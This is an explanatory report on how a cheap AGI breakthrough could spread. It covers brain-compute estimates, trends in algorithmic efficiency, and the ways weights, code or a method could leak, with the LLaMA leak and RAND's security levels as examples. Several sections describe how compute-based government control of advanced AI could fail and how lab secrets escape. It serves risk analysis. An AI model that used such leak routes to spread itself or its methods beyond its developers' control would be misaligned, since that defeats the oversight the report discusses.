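# How a sudden, cheap AGI breakthrough could spread: leaks, replication and the limits of secrecy

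## The scenario and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including carrying out long projects unaided. Most discussion of AGI assumes that a few large companies or governments will build it first, because only they can pay for the data centres used to train today's strongest AI models. In a less common scenario, someone finds a way to build AGI with very little computing power, and the method leaks.

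The scenario runs through five steps, and any of them can fail.

| Step | What has to happen | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A small group finds a method that needs little computing power | No such method exists, or AGI turns out to be expensive however people build it |
| Escape | The method, or a model built with it, gets out | The group tells nobody and guards its files well |
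| Copying or rebuilding | Outsiders get a working system of their own | Outsiders lack the hardware, the data or the unwritten know-how |
| Attempted containment | A government tries secrecy rules and arrests, too late or too weakly | The government acts while only a few people hold the method |
| Wide use | Copies run on more machines than any authority can find | Running AGI takes rare hardware, or its first holder stops everyone else |

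The more steps the scenario requires, the less likely it is to happen in full. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before it, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). At 90 per cent a step, the figure would be about 59 per cent. Nobody has measured the real odds, and there is no reason to expect them to be the same for every step.

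The steps also depend on one another, mainly through cost. If the method works on one gaming computer, many people could afford to rebuild it, and the police would have no large, power-hungry building to look for. If it takes several thousand specialised chips, rebuilding and wide use both become much less likely. Much of the disagreement about the scenario therefore comes from different assumptions about the discovery. The scenario can also skip steps, such as the leak if the discoverer publishes the method, or the arrests if the government never notices it.

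### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in how much independence they require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Steven Byrnes, who works on safety for AI modelled on the brain, gives a more concrete definition in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). An AGI in Byrnes's sense could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. This independence matters a great deal once a system spreads, because a leaked AGI does an expert's work for anyone who has it, rather than just making experts more productive as a tool that needs their supervision would.

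Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Most of this calculation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many such operations at once.

Training builds a model, usually once and at great cost. Inference is using the finished model to generate outputs from an input by applying what it learnt in training (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026, glossary). Their costs differ widely. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a single cluster of only a few.

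Even if a model is cheap to run, developers can improve its results by giving it more compute while it works on a problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls inference-time scaling. Two people with the same model can therefore get quite different results if one has a home computer and the other a data centre.

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Barnett puts the size of the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The method is the algorithm and training procedure used to build a model from scratch. A thief who takes only the weights can run or adapt that one model, but a thief who has the method can train new ones, larger or smaller, on other data and for other purposes. The method may also be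 short enough to memorize, so that searching the thief's laptop would not reveal it.

### Three ways for AGI to spread

Copying finished weights is the easiest route, because the recipient does no research or training and needs only the hardware for inference. The first holders can protect the weights much as they would any valuable file, but doing so is difficult. Barnett points out that developers normally train a frontier model with many instances of the weights on different chips and save numerous versions along the way, so copies exist in many places before any theft.

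Someone who has only the method must still train a model, which takes compute, data and enough skill to make the procedure work. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and seldom write down. With AI as companies build it today, the cost of training alone would stop nearly everyone. If AGI were cheap to train, the cost would stop very few people, and losing the method would matter at least as much as losing the weights.

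People might also rebuild AGI knowing only that it can be done. Researchers who hear that a small team built AGI on a few chips know that a cheap method exists. They can then drop approaches that depend on enormous data centres and justify the search to their funders. Server security protects the weights, and staff secrecy may protect the method, but the existence of AGI is harder to hide once its owners put it to any visible use.

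Cheap training would bring the number of people able to build AGI closer to the number able to run a copy, but the two would still differ. Byrnes guesses that training would take something like one consumer gaming GPU, and expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system from scratch. Byrnes also expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed. A government could at least hope to identify many of the people able to build AGI, but those able to run a copy might include most owners of a good computer.

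### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with machines more intelligent than people, put forward an early form of the premise in December 2008. He guessed that a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996, could hold a mind about as formidable as a human one, but added that there were "no real numbers behind it". The Singularity Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) likewise treated AI as mainly a software problem, to be solved more by new insight than by faster chips.

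In June 2011, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. He used a phrase he had picked up from someone else, "a brain in a box in a basement", to describe a scenario in which a small team works in a basement, combining some deep insights of its own with published work, and eventually builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky thought the science of intelligence was probably about ten major insights short of this.

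Hanson thought there was only a small chance that a lone team in a basement would outdo the rest of the world, but a large enough one that somebody should work on it. He argued that a mind is powerful because of the huge stock of knowledge and routines it contains, much as New York is powerful because of everything already there. A new city in the desert with a better street plan would not draw many people away. He compared the lone team to Jules Verne's Captain Nemo, and observed that in real industrial history other people copied the pioneers.

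Hanson allowed one exception, which is that engineers might some day scan a human brain and run it as software. A scan would be worthless until it was correct, and then it would work all at once. If computing were cheap by then, the first to succeed could make a great many minds very fast. A cheap method for AGI would have much the same effect, because the hardware would already be in place and only one missing piece of knowledge would have kept it from running AGI.

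In Yudkowsky's scenario, the danger is that a single AI outruns everybody before rivals can copy anything, so leaks hardly matter. The scenario in this report combines his cheap, sudden discovery with Hanson's expectation that improvements spread between projects. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on their predictions, sides with Hanson on both points. Progress after 2012 depended on continued explosive growth in compute, and an improvement to the design that most AI systems now share helps many projects at once. This record is evidence against a cheap discovery, but it also suggests that one would spread quickly if it came.

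Yudkowsky came to worry about publishing AGI research. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan records him imagining a well-paid research project on an island, where people could work on AGI without their published results bringing disaster nearer. Yudkowsky called this an impossible thought experiment and doubted that any law could delay AI for very long on a planet where computers are everywhere.

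Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, put the spread itself at the centre. Bergal's concern was a world in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one, and the essay lists conditions that would make this particularly likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software, more than compute, limits progress.
- The compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
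- Organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, whether because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get information out of researchers.

Bergal extrapolated from the machine learning of the time. Large organisations made most of the advances, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers expected one another to publish, and an organisation that stopped publishing could find it harder to recruit. Bergal also described a related case, in which safe AGI arrives first but cannot protect people against the unsafe AGI that others build soon afterwards.

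In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the followers are still close. The condition about software fits the present less well, because training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of GPUs. Bergal offered the essay as a question and was not sure that these scenarios formed a distinct class.

Bergal's essay left open where a cheap method might come from, but Byrnes has a definite answer, the human brain. Humans invented farming, science and rocket ships with the same brain design, one simple enough for a rather small genome to specify. So a learning algorithm that powerful exists, though nobody has yet worked out how to write it. Byrnes thinks large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind current chatbots, are the wrong class of algorithm. Once the right class begins to look impressive,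 Byrnes expects superhuman AI to follow after zero to 30 person-years of further research.

One objection is that somebody would already have found anything so valuable. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The brain is good evidence that a powerful general learning algorithm is possible, weaker evidence that people could run one on cheap chips, and no evidence about whether a small group would get there first. Byrnes is also in a small minority, and estimates that over 95 per cent of those working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superhuman AI.

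Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would be possible only if one group were far ahead and kept its algorithms very secret, and that even then the delay would realistically be only months. But the researchers Byrnes considers most likely to find the new method experiment with toy models and publish their results and code, so some of the essential ideas could be public before anyone recognised that they were worth hiding.

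Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and writes about a field that hardware has come to dominate. *The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. This could happen through a dramatically cheaper kind of AI, which Barnett calls speculative, but ordinary improvements in methods might gradually have the same effect. In Barnett's example, control through compute would fail once a single consumer GPU was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

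For now, AI development looks very different from the basement scenario. A few companies lead, and Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Outsiders can download and run strong models that are within a year or so of the leaders', but very few could train a rival at the frontier. Governments therefore have a short list of companies and buildings to watch, which is useful only while the most capable AI cannot be built without them.

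## How much computing power AGI might need

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and can do the full range of human intellectual work, so general intelligence does not necessarily require a data centre. The computing power a machine would need to match the brain is hard to estimate, because neuroscientists disagree about how the brain works and nobody knows which of its processes a machine would have to reproduce.

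### The brain and a gaming card

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the answer. The one he relied on most starts from spikes, the short electrical pulses that neurons send each other through junctions called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carries 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

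Carlsmith found that whole range plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent, partly because physics sets a minimum energy for computation and the brain uses little energy. He called these back-of-the-envelope numbers. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned towards low estimates.

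For comparison, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in ordinary arithmetic and draws up to 575 watts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the card's price at under $2,500.

| Computation that would match the brain | RTX 5090 cards | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP per second (low end of Carlsmith's plausible range) | 0.1 | 58 watts |
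| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 10 | 5.75 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the range) | 1,000 | 575 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ (less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more) | 10 million | 5,750 megawatts |

Ten cards would cost about $25,000. They would draw nearly 300 times as much power as a brain, but the electricity would cost only 86 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A thousand cards would make up a small data centre, and ten million would need the output of about six large nuclear reactors. The range Carlsmith considers plausible therefore runs from a laptop to a building that the police could find, and evidence from neuroscience cannot narrow it much further.

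AI programs usually work with less precise numbers than ordinary arithmetic does, and GPUs process these much faster, so a single card may do better than the table suggests. But Carlsmith assumed that the computer would have all the memory it needed and could move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Real machines often fall short on both, so they may perform worse.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues for a figure towards the lower end. He thinks 10¹⁴ is the better count of synapses and that one FLOP per spike is enough, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He expects a well-written program to need much less, because simulating hardware takes far more computation than doing its job directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them would take thousands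 of times longer. In the same way, a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it for a GPU without imitating neurons.

Byrnes therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a conservative upper limit, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ of the RTX 4090, the best gaming card when he wrote. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with that card could run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. That estimate applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, so the first version could need much more hardware.

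Others expected much higher requirements. The median forecast from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that, five years after its first demonstration, an AI that met a lower standard than von Neumann would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 3,000 RTX 5090s. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the brain's operations are very sparse and that GPUs run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way, so comparing operation counts overstates what a GPU can do.

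Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for his first figure but not his second. Byrnes still kept his overall estimate. People use only a small part of what they know at any moment, and a program might be able to leave the rest in slower storage.

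### From running AGI to training it

A person takes about 20 years, or 630 million seconds, to become a competent engineer. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 15 times as much, and GPT-4 was not an AGI. A single RTX 5090 would need 200 years to perform 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but 200 of them, costing about $500,000, could do it in a year if the work could be divided efficiently among them.

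Byrnes points out that raising an engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain does in a year of work. For large AI models, one extrapolation by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, put the same ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference beyond saying that the algorithms are different. If AGI had the brain's ratio, anyone able to run it could come close to being able to train it.

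A common objection is that a baby starts with a brain that evolution tuned over hundreds of millions of years, so a count of the brain's training should include at least some of that tuning. Byrnes accepts that evolution did some tuning, but he thinks a small team of programmers could find equivalent settings by trial and error.

Byrnes's claim that one gaming card would be enough even for training still needs an extra assumption. He expects a full training run to take a couple of weeks. Fitting 20 years of learning into two weeks means going about 520 times faster than a person, so an algorithm that used 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at human speed would need about 520 cards. To train on a single card, it would have to need about 500 times less computation. Byrnes does suggest that writing the algorithm directly could reduce the computation by perhaps a factor of 100, but he says he is stating this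 without justification.

The error would matter less than it seems. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired AI, thinks memory limits would raise the requirement for training to about 1,000 GPUs. At gaming-card prices these would cost $2.5 million, which a great many companies, universities and wealthy individuals could still afford. The number of actors able to train AGI would drop sharply only if the requirement were another hundred or thousand times higher.

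### Byrnes's case for a sudden breakthrough

Cheap hardware alone does not make a breakthrough sudden. *Foom & Doom 1* adds an argument about the algorithm, based on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same six-layered structure. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and as the main source of human intelligence. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has produced a program with practical uses.

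This algorithm is also very general. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. Byrnes expects AGI to be similarly general, so copies of the same system could work out each new job for themselves, without developers having to collect data and build training exercises for it.

Byrnes then argues that there would be a very small gap between an unimpressive prototype and superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. LLMs become useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, and he compares it to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to a skilled human's level takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little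 more.

By the time a brain-like system could do any intellectual work that LLMs cannot, its developers would already have solved nearly all the hard problems. He therefore expects the last stretch to take no more than 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. If the developers got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

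In Byrnes's scenario, a method that almost nobody had noticed would, within two years, become one that tens of thousands of actors could use to train AGI. He doubts that the developers would sell a product before they reached superintelligence, so governments would have no impressive early version to react to. He also thinks that knowing the location of every large data centre would help governments only slightly.

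All of this depends on the cortex using a learning method that is both compact and very different from those in use now. The cortex's repetitive structure and the small size of the genome are good evidence that the method is compact, but there is much less evidence that it is different. If the cortex learns in much the same way as today's neural networks, there may be no algorithm left to find that needs far less computing power, and the brain's low power consumption would mostly reflect better hardware.

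### Objections and replies

Byrnes compared the long search for a cheap AGI algorithm with the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. When he wrote, nobody had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize and the prospect of lasting fame. He argued that this did not show that the proof must be enormously complicated, since many proofs that took great effort to find look elegant afterwards. So the failure to find a cheap AGI algorithm, after decades of work and billions of dollars, is only weak evidence that none exists.

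A stronger objection is that early versions would be poor but useful, so people would see AGI coming. Byrnes associates this view with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance fairly smoothly. Developers can already make a system larger, run it faster and make many copies of it, which could make up for a half-understood algorithm and give them a valuable product well before AGI. Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if some obstacle let a system do impressive work but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one.

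One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that AGI might arrive more gradually if developers combined the new method with an LLM, or used 10²⁶ FLOP to train it to imitate the best human data. Human brains do not learn that way, but they might perform better if they did. A large company that learned of the method seems likely to try this, because it already has the data and the LLM. The method would then first appear as an improvement to existing products. A small group working in isolation might never try the combination, so the commenter's suggestion applies less to a discovery made by such a group.

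A small group might also fail to recognise a breakthrough, because some past improvements in AI have helped much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an imaginary algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. Someone testing it on a home computer would see a modest gain and might not pursue it.

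MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that most of the past decade's progress was of this kind. The researchers trained and compared models of different designs and sizes, including the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, and the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but that is about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the figure could be badly wrong. Within the measured range, the transformer's advantage clearly grew with computing power.

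In a note he added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that these patterns come from LLMs' reliance on huge amounts of data and compute, and would not carry over to brain-like AI. He may be right, but there is little precedent in the recent history of AI for what he predicts.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) responds to people who think AGI must be far away because LLMs cannot become AGI. Alexander estimates when a new method might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the best guess of the time until the next event is the time since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine more years. The chance of still waiting after *t* years is 9/(9 + *t*), which gives a 25 per cent chance that the discovery comes within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates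 to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years.

These numbers are rough, since each rests on a single interval, but they are enough for Alexander to argue that a new method could arrive about as soon as believers in LLMs expect AGI anyway. His account of what happens next is much less favourable to the basement scenario. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up their computing power. They now have it, so any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could scale it up quickly. He expects the laboratories to adopt a new method when LLMs stop improving, and progress to continue at about the same rate.

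Alexander and Byrnes therefore agree that a new method could come soon, but disagree about its effect. Alexander thinks it would extend the existing trend and benefit the owners of the largest data centres first. Byrnes thinks it would make most of that hardware unnecessary. Earlier methods did extend the trend, which supports Alexander's view, but Byrnes can cite the brain, which reached general intelligence by a route that no AI company has followed.

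### Language models in 2026

Byrnes also believes that LLMs will never become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever". When he wrote this in 2025, he expected them to remain productivity aids, like search engines and programming tools, rather than become autonomous researchers. As of December 2026, that expectation looks too pessimistic. The strongest models work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there.

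His example is also out of date. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. His narrow point still holds, because the problem turned out to be solvable after more than 150 years of failed attempts. But he chose it as a case where great rewards and effort had not been enough, and AI then helped supply what was missing.

The proof does not settle whether LLMs can become AGI. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers. Byrnes's test is whether an AI can build up a large company without human help. That takes years of decisions whose results are slow and ambiguous, so success in mathematics is only indirect evidence that LLMs could pass it. Still, anyone who was confident in 2025 that LLMs would stall should be less confident now.

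One of his two main claims could also be true without the other. LLMs might reach AGI in large data centres, and an algorithm that needs far less computing power might also exist. In that case, the world would already have AGI when the algorithm was discovered, so its spread would be less of a shock.

The results of 2026 also make it more likely that AI will find the cheap algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes considered this possibility and was not sure that he cared, because his concern is with what happens after the discovery. But it matters a good deal for leaks. If AI systems in a large company made the discovery, the algorithm's first owner would have security staff, lawyers and a reason to keep quiet. But other companies with similar systems might soon find the same thing.

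### Getting cheaper by degrees

AI also becomes cheaper without any dramatic discovery. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of what such falls in cost do. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of computation, which depends on the price and speed of hardware. Algorithms then turn that computation into performance, *p*:

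*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ stands for the hardware and *f*ₐ for the algorithms. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. This is the access effect. There is also a performance effect, in which the same spending buys better performance, so those who could already afford the best systems can build even better ones.

Suppose a dangerous ability costs $10 billion to train today and the cost falls tenfold each year. A company with $1 billion to spend can reach it after one year, a smaller firm with $10 million after three, and an individual with $10,000 after six. By then, the company has had the ability for five years and can still spend 100,000 times as much on training as the individual. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and that everyone else will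 follow.

Extra computing power gives less of a lead where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a billion dollars could not buy a noticeably better one today. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling for general intelligence. Some harms, however, require only a fixed level of ability. As Byrnes argues, an AI that can design a pandemic can still do so even if somebody else has a smarter one.

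The model leaves out the rapid growth in large companies' spending, which widens their lead, and the fact that they now keep many of their improvements secret. It also leaves out the release of model weights, which narrows the gap by letting people use AI models they could never have trained. For a sudden breakthrough, its most important assumption is that everyone shares the same improvements. If only a small group knew a far more efficient algorithm, it could outperform companies with much larger budgets until they learned the method too.

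### How fast costs fall

According to Barnett, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is wide for something researchers have repeatedly tried to measure, and its two ends describe somewhat different things.

The lower figure comes mainly from studies of pre-training, the long first stage in which an LLM learns to predict text. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes lists three estimates that agree closely, with the required compute halving every six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold reduction each year. Pre-training estimates leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason through problems and follow instructions. Much of the recent improvement has come from this later stage.

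The higher figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers complete models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher took a series of scores on a combined benchmark and measured how quickly the minimum training compute used to reach each one fell. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. For the following year, Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

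Scher measured how much computing power it takes to match an ability that another developer has already reached. Followers know that their goal is possible, and they can often use the leader's model to help train their own. DistilBERT was an early case of distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took 3 per cent of its training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. So although a fast rate of catching up is a good guide to how quickly an existing ability spreads, it is a poor guide to how little compute a newcomer would have needed to create it.

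The data are also limited. Scher's estimates for individual scores ranged from about 2 times a year to 30,000, and some relied on only two or three record-setting models. A critic argued in the comments that such a wide range showed the method was unreliable, and suggested that two unusually wasteful models were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded that point but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks. The critic did agree that three times a year was too low an estimate for catching up, and made a forecast that implied a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year.

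Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) collects published estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year. With their margins of error, the estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times. Ho's best guess for all of training is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but Ho is suspicious even of this number. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are not very different. Ho attributes much of the gain to better training data, and some of it to methods that help more as training runs grow.

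If Ho is right, the trend depends on things a small group would lack. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on good data, and some gains appear only in training runs too large for one graphics card. Costs might then fall quickly for those companies and much more slowly for small groups.

### What one gaming card can already do

There are direct measurements of the computing power needed to run a model, as distinct from training one. Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, a single RTX 5090 gaming card could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in December 2024. By July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which is small enough to run on one gaming card, scored 74 per cent.

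Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer than the benchmarks suggest. Its figures also predate the models of 2026 that work for long periods or in large teams. A gaming card can run one copy of a small model, but not hundreds of copies of a large one at once. If AGI depends on long periods of work or large teams of models, home users could fall further behind than a test of science questions suggests.

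These small models also cost much more to create than the card that runs them. Developers trained some of them on the outputs of much larger systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, distilled a 32-billion-parameter model from its R1. The lag suggests that if somebody released AGI weights, people might be able to run a version on a home computer within a year or so, but not that they could train one there.

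### How a breakthrough would remove the delay

Suppose a model with some important ability takes 100,000 GPUs to train today, the upper figure in Barnett's example. For one GPU to train it in the same time, the compute required would have to fall 100,000-fold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log(100,000)/log(*r*) years.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Where the rate comes from | Years until one GPU is enough |
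|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Estimates for pre-training | 10.5 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 5.0 |
| 20 times | Scher's expectation for catching up | 3.8 |
| 60 times | Scher's highest main result | 2.8 |

Better hardware would shorten the wait a little. If GPUs also doubled in performance per dollar every two years, as they did from 2006 to 2021, the cost of the job would fall 100,000-fold in about 8 years at the slowest rate in the table and 2.6 years at the fastest. All these figures assume that the trend continues down to a single GPU, which is doubtful if much of the progress depends on large training runs.

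On the gradual path, the number of people able to train the model grows in stages. Training takes 10,000 GPUs after the first tenfold fall, then 1,000, then 100. Large companies encounter any dangerous abilities first, while no one else can produce them. Governments can tighten the rules as the requirement falls and pay for defences before the ability reaches everyone. If the requirement fell 60-fold each year, they would have less than three years to do this, which is not long for legislation.

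A single discovery that cut the computing power needed for training 100,000-fold would complete this process at once. The remaining delay would be the time others needed to learn the method and run it, and Byrnes expects a training run to take only weeks. A smaller, 1,000-fold cut would still remove most of the wait. Ordinary progress would then have to supply only the last factor of 100, which would take 4.2 years at a 3-fold improvement a year and 1.1 years at a 60-fold improvement.

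Nothing like this has happened in AI so far. MIT FutureTech attributed a 20,000-fold gain to better algorithms, but that gain built up over years, and the figure is an estimate for large training runs. In the small experiments that a basement team could afford, the transformer was 6 to 26 times better than what came before it.

Large companies would also gain from such a discovery. Once they had the method, they could run it on 100,000 GPUs, and if it kept improving with more compute, their systems would be far ahead of anything on a home computer. But nobody would have to wait for new hardware to be built. By January 2023, a few months after the RTX 4090 went on sale, Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 of them, mostly to gamers.

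## How the secret could get out

If people already have the hardware for a cheap AGI at home, they lack only the method or a finished copy. The group that made the discovery would have to protect its model's weights, the training code and the idea behind that code. These differ so much in size that a precaution that protects one may not protect another.

### Weights, code and method

The weights of a top open model fill about a terabyte. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, puts a complex training system at tens of thousands of lines of code, but notes that a few sentences are enough to explain some valuable techniques. The table below assumes 50,000 lines of code and a method that fits on five pages.

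| What gets out | Rough size | Time to send at 100 megabits per second | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | Hardware to run the model |
| Training code | 2 megabytes | Under a second | Data, compute and skill to train a model |
| Written method | 15 kilobytes | About a thousandth of a second | The same, plus the work of writing the code |

Someone could read the five pages aloud in about 17 minutes, or learn them by heart.

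A company can protect a very large file by keeping it on a few servers and limiting how much data leaves them. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte would take 100 days, which would give the security staff a good chance of noticing. But the five-page method would use less than two millionths of one day's allowance. The limit would also protect the weights of a cheap AGI less well than those of a large LLM. If the AGI's weights took up 10 to 100 gigabytes, the range of Byrnes's guesses for what an adult brain stores, copying them would take one to ten days.

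Where a secret is kept matters as well as how large it is. From the second of its five security levels upwards, RAND recommends that companies store model weights only on servers and never on laptops, which rules out every attack that depends on getting hold of a laptop. No company could apply that rule to a method, because researchers write methods down on their own machines, discuss them in messages and meetings, and remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

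Anyone who obtains a model's weights can use the model right away if they have the hardware to run it, which can be expensive. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) quotes an estimate that the equipment needed to run Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs $4 million to $6 million per rack. Anyone with the weights can also learn part of the method by examining how the developers designed the model.

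A stolen method takes longer to exploit than a stolen model, but may be worth more. The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had obtained this technique before its inventors published it could have improved every LLM they trained afterwards. They would have needed data, engineers and a great deal of compute, or a buyer who had them. A method for cheap AGI would largely remove the need for compute, although a five-page description might still leave out tacit knowledge.

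### Release by someone who has a copy

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Meta asked websites to remove them, but it could not recover copies that people had already downloaded. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but its size did little to slow its spread.

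The LLaMA leak gave away the models' weights. Meta had already published a paper on how it trained the models, but few of the people who downloaded the weights could have paid for the training themselves. The leak also shows that a developer can lose control of a model it has never released to the public. Meta had sent the files to many people outside the company, any one of whom could have leaked them through carelessness or defiance.

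A group that shared its weights with nobody would avoid this risk, but one of its members could still publish the method. Scientists publish for credit, on principle and out of habit, and the researchers Byrnes considers most likely to find a cheap algorithm already share their results and code. A member who thought that no company or government should have AGI to itself would have another reason to publish. Once published, the method would reach every competent reader at the same time.

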